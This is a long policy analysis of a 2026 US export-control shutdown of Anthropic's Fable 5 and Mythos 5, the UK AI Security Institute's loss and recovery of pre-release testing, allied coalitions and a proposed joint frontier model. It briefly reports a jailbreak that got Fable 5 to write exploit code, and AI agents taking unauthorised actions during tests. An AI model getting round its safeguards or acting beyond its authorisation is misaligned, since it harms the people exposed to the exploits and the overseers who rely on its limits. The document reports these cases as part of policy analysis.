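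On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit powerful models for government review before release. Reviews would be voluntary and last up to 30 days. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days, but lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). More important for allies, the order would let the American government see each model before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defence think tank RUSI.

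Anthropic, by contrast, was expanding access to its models. On the day of the order it announced wider access to Mythos, and in early June it offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and the EU lost the access it had just been offered.

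The immediate cause was a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive then raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

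Concern about China may have been a second motive. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials suspected of ties to China. If the report is right, one ally's company helped bring about an order that affected all the other allies. Concern about China can't fully explain the order, though, because the administration had been loosening its controls on selling advanced chips there. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling".

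### Treating access as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. The department often uses such letters to stop chip equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

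Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation, section 744.22, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

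The regulation is an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Leeds. Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model as an export, although a user in Britain only sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays where it was. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it had none.

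The department's best reply would be that users can copy a model by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an example from ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but under the rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as exporting the source code. It is hard to see why laborious copying should count for an AI model when it doesn't count for ordinary software.

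Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made similar arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Its case was still pending when the department lifted the controls a week later. That decision ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but left the statute and the regulation in force. The department can therefore send another such letter unless a court or Congress prevents it.

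A court victory would give allies only partial protection, because the government can also ask developers to restrict access, which requires no legal authority. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and it had good reason to, having just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight.

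### The appeals at the G7

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for selected allies.

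G7 leaders were then meeting in Évian-les-Bains, France. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical systems. European leaders met Trump together with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the heads of other AI companies. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion.

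At the summit, governments also tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House reports the attempt but not the proposed members or terms. A place in such a scheme would help Britain or Japan more than another emergency appeal, because their companies could rely on it when planning. But limited places would encourage allies to compete with one another when they might do better bargaining together.

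On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted "trusted partners", which were certain American organisations rather than countries. The exemptions let these organisations use Mythos 5 and covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. A British company still could not use the model to defend its own network, even though a British engineer at one of the American organisations could use it.

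The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access then looked like this:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | Public worldwide | Selected American organisations, with others to follow |

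Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was still working with the government to give more partners, both American and foreign, access to Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September.

### Why the Commerce Department lifted the controls

The best-documented explanation is that Anthropic fixed the flaw and offered the government more influence. It trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's model-testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

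The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common safety standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the department's decision to these commitments. The public account from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is compatible with this. He wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

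Technical evidence alone was apparently not enough to end the controls. On the day of the order, Anthropic argued that rival models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight models, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the exploit that had caused the alarm. If the department had cared only about whether Fable 5 added a new danger, it could have lifted the controls within days. Instead, it waited until Anthropic had changed the product and promised closer cooperation.

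The ban's domestic effects probably contributed too, though the evidence is circumstantial. American users had lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. More than 80 security specialists, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter arguing that the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws. The exemptions of 26 June fit this explanation, since they went first to organisations that run or defend American infrastructure.

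The order also hurt American exports. The administration wanted other countries to buy American AI, and Kerry argues that the order gave them a reason to build their own. Kerry was in government in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and recalls that officials at first discussed the scandal only as a national security issue. They recognized the commercial damage later, and new safeguards followed in 2014. That precedent suggests that lost exports might eventually change American policy, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal in less than three weeks.

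The public record of allied pressure consists of a refusal and an inconclusive meeting. American officials may have considered the diplomatic harm in private, and allies did get the worldwide reversal they wanted. But the order in which access returned suggests that allies were not the priority. For an ally trying to understand the episode, the most important fact is that Anthropic got its product back by negotiating, with help from American customers who also wanted it back.

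### Did the order breach access parity?

Leicht called Fable "a red herring" in the debate about whether allies can secure reliable access. Nobody could use Fable 5 while the order was in force, so the British and American markets still had equal access. On this view, the order is weak evidence about whether compute-for-access deals would work, because those deals protect against a different danger, that American companies will have the best AI and their foreign competitors won't.

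Leicht expects this danger mostly when security worries are mild. If a model is safe enough to sell to every company in the United States without serious checks, the government has a weak security case for keeping it from Britain or Japan. Some reporting supports Leicht's reading of June. City AM relayed reports that officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, published by aifrontiersmedia, finds it plausible that officials used export controls simply because they were the available tool.

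Even so, parity survived partly by accident. The letter barred only foreigners, but Americans also lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users within 90 minutes. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. With that data, it could obey an identical letter by cutting off only foreigners. The allies would then lose access, and there would be much less American pressure to restore it.

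Mythos 5 also fits Leicht's argument less well. From 26 June, selected American organisations had access to it and their foreign counterparts did not, but Leicht treats this kind of restricted model separately. To get it, an ally's companies would have to meet security standards that would probably come from Washington and would include limits on ties to China. Leicht thinks exceptions for trustworthy allies are then fairly easy to obtain, as long as someone involved in the decision has a reason to ask for one.

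Britain's experience in June is evidence against that optimism. It was one of America's closest allies, and its government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it still had "zero chance" of an exemption. It might have done better if the dispute had concerned a single British company with good security rather than the whole British market.

### The AI Security Institute loses early access

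On 1 September Anthropic released new versions of both models. It did not give one of them, Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had early access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' report that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

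On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

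An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But in the preceding weeks the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its early September release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement. Either American testers had already finished with that model, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

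It is also likely, but unconfirmed, that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, presents the decision as a response to the White House. But Anthropic withheld the model before anyone reported the request, and it gave no public reason. It said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

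Losing early access matters even when a model soon goes on sale. A flaw found before release can be fixed before anyone exploits it, and outside testers often need a version with fewer safeguards to learn what a model can do. The institute could presumably use Opus 5.5 as any customer could once it was public, but it had no such option with Mythos 5.1, which has no public version.

### What British testers can offer

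The institute is an unusual source of leverage because Britain built it quickly with public money and skilled staff, without owning a mine or a chip factory. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than CAISI.

The institute's work is useful to developers. In April it tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. From such results, a company and its government can learn how dangerous a model is before criminals do. The institute, American officials and private testers then spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic cited this testing on 12 June in defence of the model. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration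 to improve frontier AI model security* reports that such cooperation was already established by October 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI described working with both governments' testers to strengthen their safeguards.

British testers also find things that developers might prefer not to publicise. In August they caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions during tests. Their independence is valuable to the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own reviews while the June executive order took effect, so the British testers' independence may now be even more valuable. It could also make the institute less welcome in Washington. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, suggested that Americans might see a British-led network of testers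 as an attempt to govern their technology from abroad.

Testing is a weak bargaining tool for Britain because refusing to test American models would deprive it of the early warning it wants. The Dutch government, by contrast, can threaten to withhold machines because it can manage without the customer for a while. The institute is therefore better understood as a service that makes cooperation attractive than as something Britain could threaten to take away.

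American testers can also replace the British institute over time. Under the June settlement, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside American government evaluators and give them significant computing power. If other developers do the same, CAISI should improve quickly. The British testers' skill depends on regular practice with the newest models, so each launch they miss would leave them a little further behind. McBride called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious". That may be too harsh, since a second team can find flaws that a good first team has missed, but Britain would be unwise to assume that its present advantage will last.

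### Why the White House changed its mind in October

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the White House. Reuters' account, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), included no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives.

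The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. This is the clearest sign in either episode that allied pressure worked, but it is one newspaper's explanation, and British officials had an obvious interest in giving it.

Other causes may have contributed. The request was to hold models back only until American tests were complete, and by 11 October the September models had been public for almost three weeks. That would explain why Britain received those models, but not why the White House abandoned the rule for later ones. The administration was also becoming more willing to supervise AI companies. On 9 October its new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This interest in dangerous failures may have given the administration more use for people who are good at finding them.

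Britain does not seem to have dropped its own plans for regulation in exchange for the reversal. The day after the report, Narayan was due to argue in a London speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, had also promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards.

Britain asked for much less in October than in June. Starmer had asked the United States to let a whole country use models that Washington considered dangerous. Narayan asked it to let one group of government specialists examine models, as they had done for years, and Washington stood to learn from the results. An ally is probably most likely to succeed when it makes a limited request that benefits American security and does not force the White House to retreat in public.

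The institute's position remains insecure. The White House withdrew an objection but did not require any developer to submit a model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, had already complained in September that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling AI there, but developers might then delay releasing their models in Britain. Restored testing also does not help British companies get frontier models on the same day as their American competitors.

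### How much comfort to take from a quick reversal

RUSI concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, similarly wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Both are right about the speed, but the public got Fable 5 back after 19 days. Leicht's main worry is that American companies might have the best models to themselves for four to twelve months and use the time to pull ahead in research, but nothing close to that happened.

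The June order was also a mild test of dependence on American models. The Next Web reported that hospitals and financial firms in Britain had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few can have got far. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. Losing every American model for 19 days, or losing a model that an economy had relied on for a year, would do far more damage.

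Access returned quickly because Anthropic could repair a jailbreak, and the White House could review a model and then let the British see it. Neither step would help if a future administration withheld a model to keep American companies ahead. The closing-window argument is mainly about that situation, which no ally had to face openly in 2026.

The government's control over access has become more routine. In early August officials met technology companies to settle how pre-release reviews would work. The reviews would apply only to "closed" models, which developers run on their own systems and don't let others download, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The details had not yet been published. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government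 approval for the partners who receive their most sensitive models. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary.

Allies could gain from a settled procedure if it gave them published criteria and a deadline for decisions. So far they have neither, even after the San Francisco Declaration of November. Allies negotiating now could ask Washington to consider their approved organisations at the same time as American ones, and to commit in writing to early testing like the AI Security Institute's. The United States has shown no sign of giving up its power to block a dangerous model, and neither request would require it to.

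## Allied coalitions and a jointly built frontier model

When the United States cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Britain sought its own exemption and didn't get one. Allied governments might do better together, by bargaining as a bloc or by building their own frontier model. In September 2026 twenty countries jointly called for AI safety rules, but they didn't ask for access to models, and Britain, Japan and South Korea weren't among them at the start. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion and doubts that anyone will pay for it.

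### Why coalitions help and why members leave

A group of allies can make threats that none of them could make alone. The leader might replace one country's product, but it would struggle to replace Dutch machines and South Korean memory at the same time. Punishing the whole group would also hurt the leader more, because tariffs on ten trading partners raise its domestic prices far more than tariffs on one.

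But the leader can break up the group by paying one member to leave. Suppose three allies would each gain 10 from a joint deal, and their threat works only if all three take part. Meeting their demands would cost the leader 30, so it would save 19 by paying one of them 11 to leave.

A smaller bribe works if the allies doubt one another. Suppose the leader offers each ally 6 to leave, and an ally that stays while the coalition collapses loses 3 to retaliation. If *q* is the chance that all the others stay, staying is worth 10*q* − 3(1 − *q*), which exceeds 6 only when *q* is above about 69 per cent. If an ally has two partners who decide independently, it has to think each is at least 83 per cent likely to stay. With six partners, the figure rises to 94 per cent, so a larger coalition can be more fragile if it needs every member.

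If a coalition of seven countries can carry out its threat with only six, the confidence each needs in the others falls from 94 to about 82 per cent. But a spare member helps only if it can supply the same thing as the country that left. Norway could replace Australia as a host for data centres, but no other country could supply EUV machines if the Netherlands left, so Washington would know to approach the Dutch first.

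The allies are also vulnerable to different kinds of retaliation. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops, Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, and European governments want American intelligence for Ukraine. They want different favours too. The Dutch want to protect ASML's sales to China, while Britain wants early access to new models for its testers. Washington can therefore offer each of them something while giving up little.

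Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, asks whether Britain's partners could count on it to refuse if America offered it huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to be reliable coalition members for now, though relations with Washington can sour quickly, as Canada's have.

An ally that takes such an offer also risks losing what it was promised, because the leader has less reason to keep providing it once the coalition has collapsed. The ally should therefore insist on receiving everything up front.

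### The diplomatic push of autumn 2026

The push began partly in text messages between leaders, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked Mark Carney to join a plan for regulating AI, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Around the same time, Carney was discussing the subject with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose government had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

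On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a two-page appeal. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

- AI companies should adopt safety protocols, mandatory testing and independent audits.
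- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passed certain levels of capability.

President Trump responded at the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Støre told Zeff and colleagues that, as he heard it, Trump cared only about beating China.

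The refusal matters because inspectors can't verify what frontier developers are doing without entering American laboratories. The signatories would have to persuade Washington to allow it or make a refusal costly. The Netherlands and Germany supply things that American chipmaking needs, but Japan and South Korea, which supply others, had not signed, and neither had Britain. All three of those absent governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, the American-led statement on AI supply chains, that November:

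| Government | Støre–Stubb appeal at launch | San Francisco Declaration at signing | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | No | EUV machines |
| Germany | Yes | No | Mirrors for EUV machines |
| Canada, Norway | Yes | No | Data-centre sites and electricity |
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | Yes | Data-centre sites and investment |
| Japan | No | Yes | Photoresist and chipmaking equipment |
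| South Korea | No | Yes | High-bandwidth memory |
| UK | No | Yes | Expertise in testing models |

A government can sign both without contradicting itself, since one concerns safety and the other supply chains. Still, the pattern fits Leicht's expectation that Britain, Japan and South Korea would stay close to Washington.

Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large economies, created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It agrees on standards for banks and other financial firms but relies on national regulators to apply them. The United States joined from the start, soon after some of its largest banks had failed. AI has caused no comparable shock there, and if the United States stayed out of a similar board for AI, that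 board would be setting standards for companies whose own government rejected those standards.

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). He seemed reluctant to say that Canada was leading the effort. In November, Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

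Canada and the European Union launched a broad economic and security partnership, the Alliance for the Future, at their summit in Montréal on 30 October. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts had urged them to adopt a "Middle Power Charter", modelled on Roosevelt and Churchill's Atlantic Charter of 1941. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), the two promised to work together on the foundations of AI, including "trusted and sovereign" cloud services, computing, data and models. Canada will also join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). These steps should make both sides a little less dependent on American suppliers, which improves their outside option without threatening Washington.

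In November Canada signed another statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with other governments and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opens by calling for advanced AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all". An ally could quote that phrase when asking Anthropic or OpenAI for access, although a contract would be worth far more.

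The next opportunity is the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027, where Andy Burnham has promised to pursue common safety standards. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* argues for using the summit to show that the two countries can lead a coalition of middle powers. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so it is a poor place to organise pressure on either. It is better suited to rules that both might accept for their own safety, such as prompt reporting of dangerous incidents.

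All of these initiatives so far rely on persuasion. That made them easy to join, because a government that signed an appeal for safety risked little more than annoying the United States. It also means they haven't yet shown whether allies would stay united under pressure.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would use economic force to stop anyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence. The coalition's trade restrictions would start with AI products and could escalate to complete economic isolation.

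A companion paper considers what would happen without such an agreement. If AI could give one state overwhelming military power, the superpowers would race to develop it. One of them might win and dominate the rest, a losing superpower might attack while it still could, or people might lose control of the AI. A middle power that backed one side would need that side to win without a devastating war, keep control of its AI and respect its ally's independence indefinitely.

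The coalition has to act early because sanctions deter a superpower less as it gets closer to victory. Suppose isolation costs the superpower 5 per cent of its yearly output each year, and it values total victory at one year's output. If superintelligence is eight years away and the superpower has a 20 per cent chance of winning, continuing would cost it 40 per cent of a year's output for an expected gain of 20 per cent, so it should stop. If superintelligence is one year away and the superpower's chance has risen to 60 per cent, continuing would cost it 5 per cent for an expected gain of 60 per cent. Isolation would then have to cost more than 60 per cent of that year's output to deter it.

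The agreement's threshold of 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population would be hard to reach. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of the output but only about 9 per cent of the population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Most of these additional countries contribute little to the chip supply chain, and some might reasonably care more about getting AI than about stopping it. The 20 countries that backed the Støre–Stubb appeal fall short on both counts, with roughly 15 per cent of output and 6 per cent of population, and the appeal commits them to much less than the agreement would.

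One objection is that the members would suffer too. The United States and China together produce more than two-fifths of the world's output, and if both kept building, the members would have to cut themselves off from both. Gradual escalation partly answers this, since restricting trade in AI products would hurt the members much less than a full embargo. But a superpower may doubt that the members would ever carry out the later stages, given the harm to their own economies.

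Sanctions could also speed up the race. A superpower that expected to lose access to Dutch machines would have reason to use the chips it already had as fast as possible. Outsiders can also detect a large data centre being built more easily than a better training method, so the coalition might escalate too late, or against a country that had stopped.

Washington could again try to buy off individual members. The best reply is that a government that believed superintelligence would kill its citizens or end its independence wouldn't give up the coalition's protection for a tariff cut. The coalition's strength would therefore depend on how strongly its members believed in the danger. Leicht thinks middle powers still underestimate AI progress, so most probably don't yet believe in the danger strongly enough to refuse such offers. Their belief may grow as AI becomes more powerful, but by then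 sanctions will deter less.

Whichever superpower was behind, the United States or China, might also join, since it would gain from a halt. Its membership would make the coalition much more powerful. But if China joined, the other members would be taking part in an embargo on the United States alongside its main rival. Japan and South Korea could hardly do so while American troops defended them.

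### Leicht's joint frontier project

Another response is to build a frontier model together. *The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote within days of the June shutdown, describes how a group of democracies might do it in four years. Leicht would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, but would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and let others join later.

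The project would operate like a private company, the only kind of organisation known to have produced frontier models. Each government would appoint a senior official, or "czar", to deal with it and otherwise leave the researchers alone. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere would be bought for their staff and data but would not lead the work, since they had failed to reach the frontier.

Leicht's rough estimates add up as follows:

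| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
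| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The staff figure covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others, many hired from American developers. Leicht allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, though 150 people at the stated $5–8 million a year would cost only $3–5 billion. The new staff would bring knowledge of how frontier laboratories work, but hiring may no longer provide this knowledge as developers share less of their research even among their own employees.

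The EU, Canada and Australia could afford the project. At $125 billion a year, it would take about 0.5 per cent of their combined output. But their existing computers would contribute little. Germany's JUPITER, one of the most powerful machines in the European programme that Canada is joining, has about 24,000 AI chips, less than 1 per cent of what Leicht thinks the project needs.

To stop members from leaving, Leicht wants them to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no right to take it back. In the earlier example, suppose each ally commits 5 and loses it if it leaves or the coalition collapses. Leaving is now worth 6 − 5 = 1, and staying in a coalition that collapses is worth −3 − 5 = −8. An ally should now stay if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the others will stay, down from 69 per cent. But a government that doubts its partners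 will be more reluctant to commit anything at all.

Even if the allies pooled their money, the US government could stop the project from buying American chips. To prevent that, the allies would have to threaten to withhold supplies that Nvidia and its manufacturers need. Leicht admits that this would use up leverage they might otherwise apply to access deals.

The project would also depend on American AI agents, at least at first. These agents already write and run much of the code in frontier laboratories, so researchers without them would work far more slowly. But the project would be trying to catch up with the companies that sell the best agents, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht hopes that one of these companies would sell access anyway, because it didn't take the project seriously or wanted the money. The project would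 then build its own agents as soon as it could. It could start with Chinese models that anyone can download, though this would make catching up harder.

Leicht expects the project to release a frontier model about two years after launch if all goes well. The project would then need paying customers to fund the next model. Leicht suggests starting with government contracts and encouraging companies in member countries to buy from the project, but warns that Europe has often found it harder to build successful software businesses than large infrastructure.

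### What a six-month delay would cost

Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that if governments took six months to approve the project, its price would rise by at least $100 billion, or roughly $550 million a day. By the time they agreed to pay $600 billion, the price might have reached $1 trillion. By the six-month estimate, the project would cost about $600 billion if approved in December 2026.

The increase arises because the project has to catch competitors who keep buying more computing power, even though a given amount of it usually gets cheaper. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposes a similar partnership modelled on CERN and Airbus, projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A year later, just five of those companies were on course to spend more than twice that. A late buyer has to outbid them for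 chips that are mostly promised to other buyers.

Leicht gives two more causes. As American developers pull further ahead, they become less willing to sell their best coding agents to a competitor. As American officials take AI more seriously, they become more likely to retaliate. More money would not necessarily overcome either obstacle. If Washington decided to block the chips, even $1 trillion might not be enough.

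Allies may have reason to wait even if the project's price is rising. Suppose a six-month wait would show whether American access deals were reliable enough to make the project unnecessary. Starting now would cost $500 billion either way, while waiting would cost $600 billion only if the project were still needed. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the project proves unnecessary is above one in six.

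The calculation changes if waiting could make the project impossible. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the allies will need the model, and that it would be worth $1 trillion to them if they do and nothing if they don't. Starting now has an expected net value of $200 billion (70 per cent of $1 trillion, minus the $500 billion cost). Waiting is worth $280 billion if the project remains possible, so it is better unless the risk of losing the chance is above about 29 per cent. This leaves out the value of having the model six months sooner, which could be large if AI advanced quickly.

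Leicht prefers to try access deals first, but would support the project if Washington blocked those deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries, and if governments were truly willing to pay for it. Still, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the project was "probably just not going to happen".

### Cheaper alternatives

Leicht argues that governments that can't raise $500 billion would gain little from the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Allies could buy the best American models for as long as the United States sold them. If it kept them secret, a follower would have nothing to copy and its model would fall further behind.

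Leicht's reasoning leaves out temporary cut-offs like the one in June, when a slightly older model under allied control could have kept hospitals and companies running. Elsewhere Leicht recommends keeping such a model as a fallback, so the disagreement is about how much safety it would provide. guywj worries that *The Moonshot* could become a case for doing nothing, because it dismisses anything short of the full project. Brookings takes a similar view, accepting that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but thinks that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology.

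Other writers would rather give allies a place in the American effort. Under Davidson's plan for Forethought, allies would seek access to American models and buy large stakes in the companies that make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a single public-private project. The proposal also includes international inspections and would bar countries without approved safety rules from importing advanced chips.

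An American-led project would avoid the struggle over chips and coding agents, and allied researchers would learn how to build a frontier model, much as British physicists learned about the bomb at Los Alamos. But the allies would again depend on American goodwill. They could reduce that risk by insisting that some of the computers and a full copy of each model be kept in their own countries. They would have to insist on this before handing over their money and best researchers.

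## Devices meant to bind a future leader

An ally that doubts the leader's promises can try to ensure that the leader would lose by breaking them. Proposals range from treaties to kill switches on American data centres. These devices work only if breaking a promise would still do the leader more harm than good once it has a decisive lead. Most would fail because they rely on courts, voters or trading partners that such a leader could ignore. The few that might work give allies physical control over the computers that run the leader's AI, and the US government would resist those most.

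Patell and Guest show in a simple model that a leader can't make its promises more credible through sacrifices that are the same whether or not it keeps its word. A government that meant no harm might spend billions on goodwill projects abroad to show it, but one that planned to cheat would spend the money too, because it would gain even more from keeping other countries calm until it was ready.

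### Kill switches in American data centres

Davidson's plan for Forethought includes *kill switches*, which would let allies disable or destroy American data centres. Allies would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep supplying frontier models. If the United States later withdrew access to the models, the allies could destroy the data centres. Davidson expects allies to demand kill switches only late, once governments understand how much power AI can bring.

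Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group that published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Each country could shut down the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains one method in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Every chip would need regular coded messages from the rival country and would stop working without them. In an allied version, Japan or the Netherlands might send the codes.

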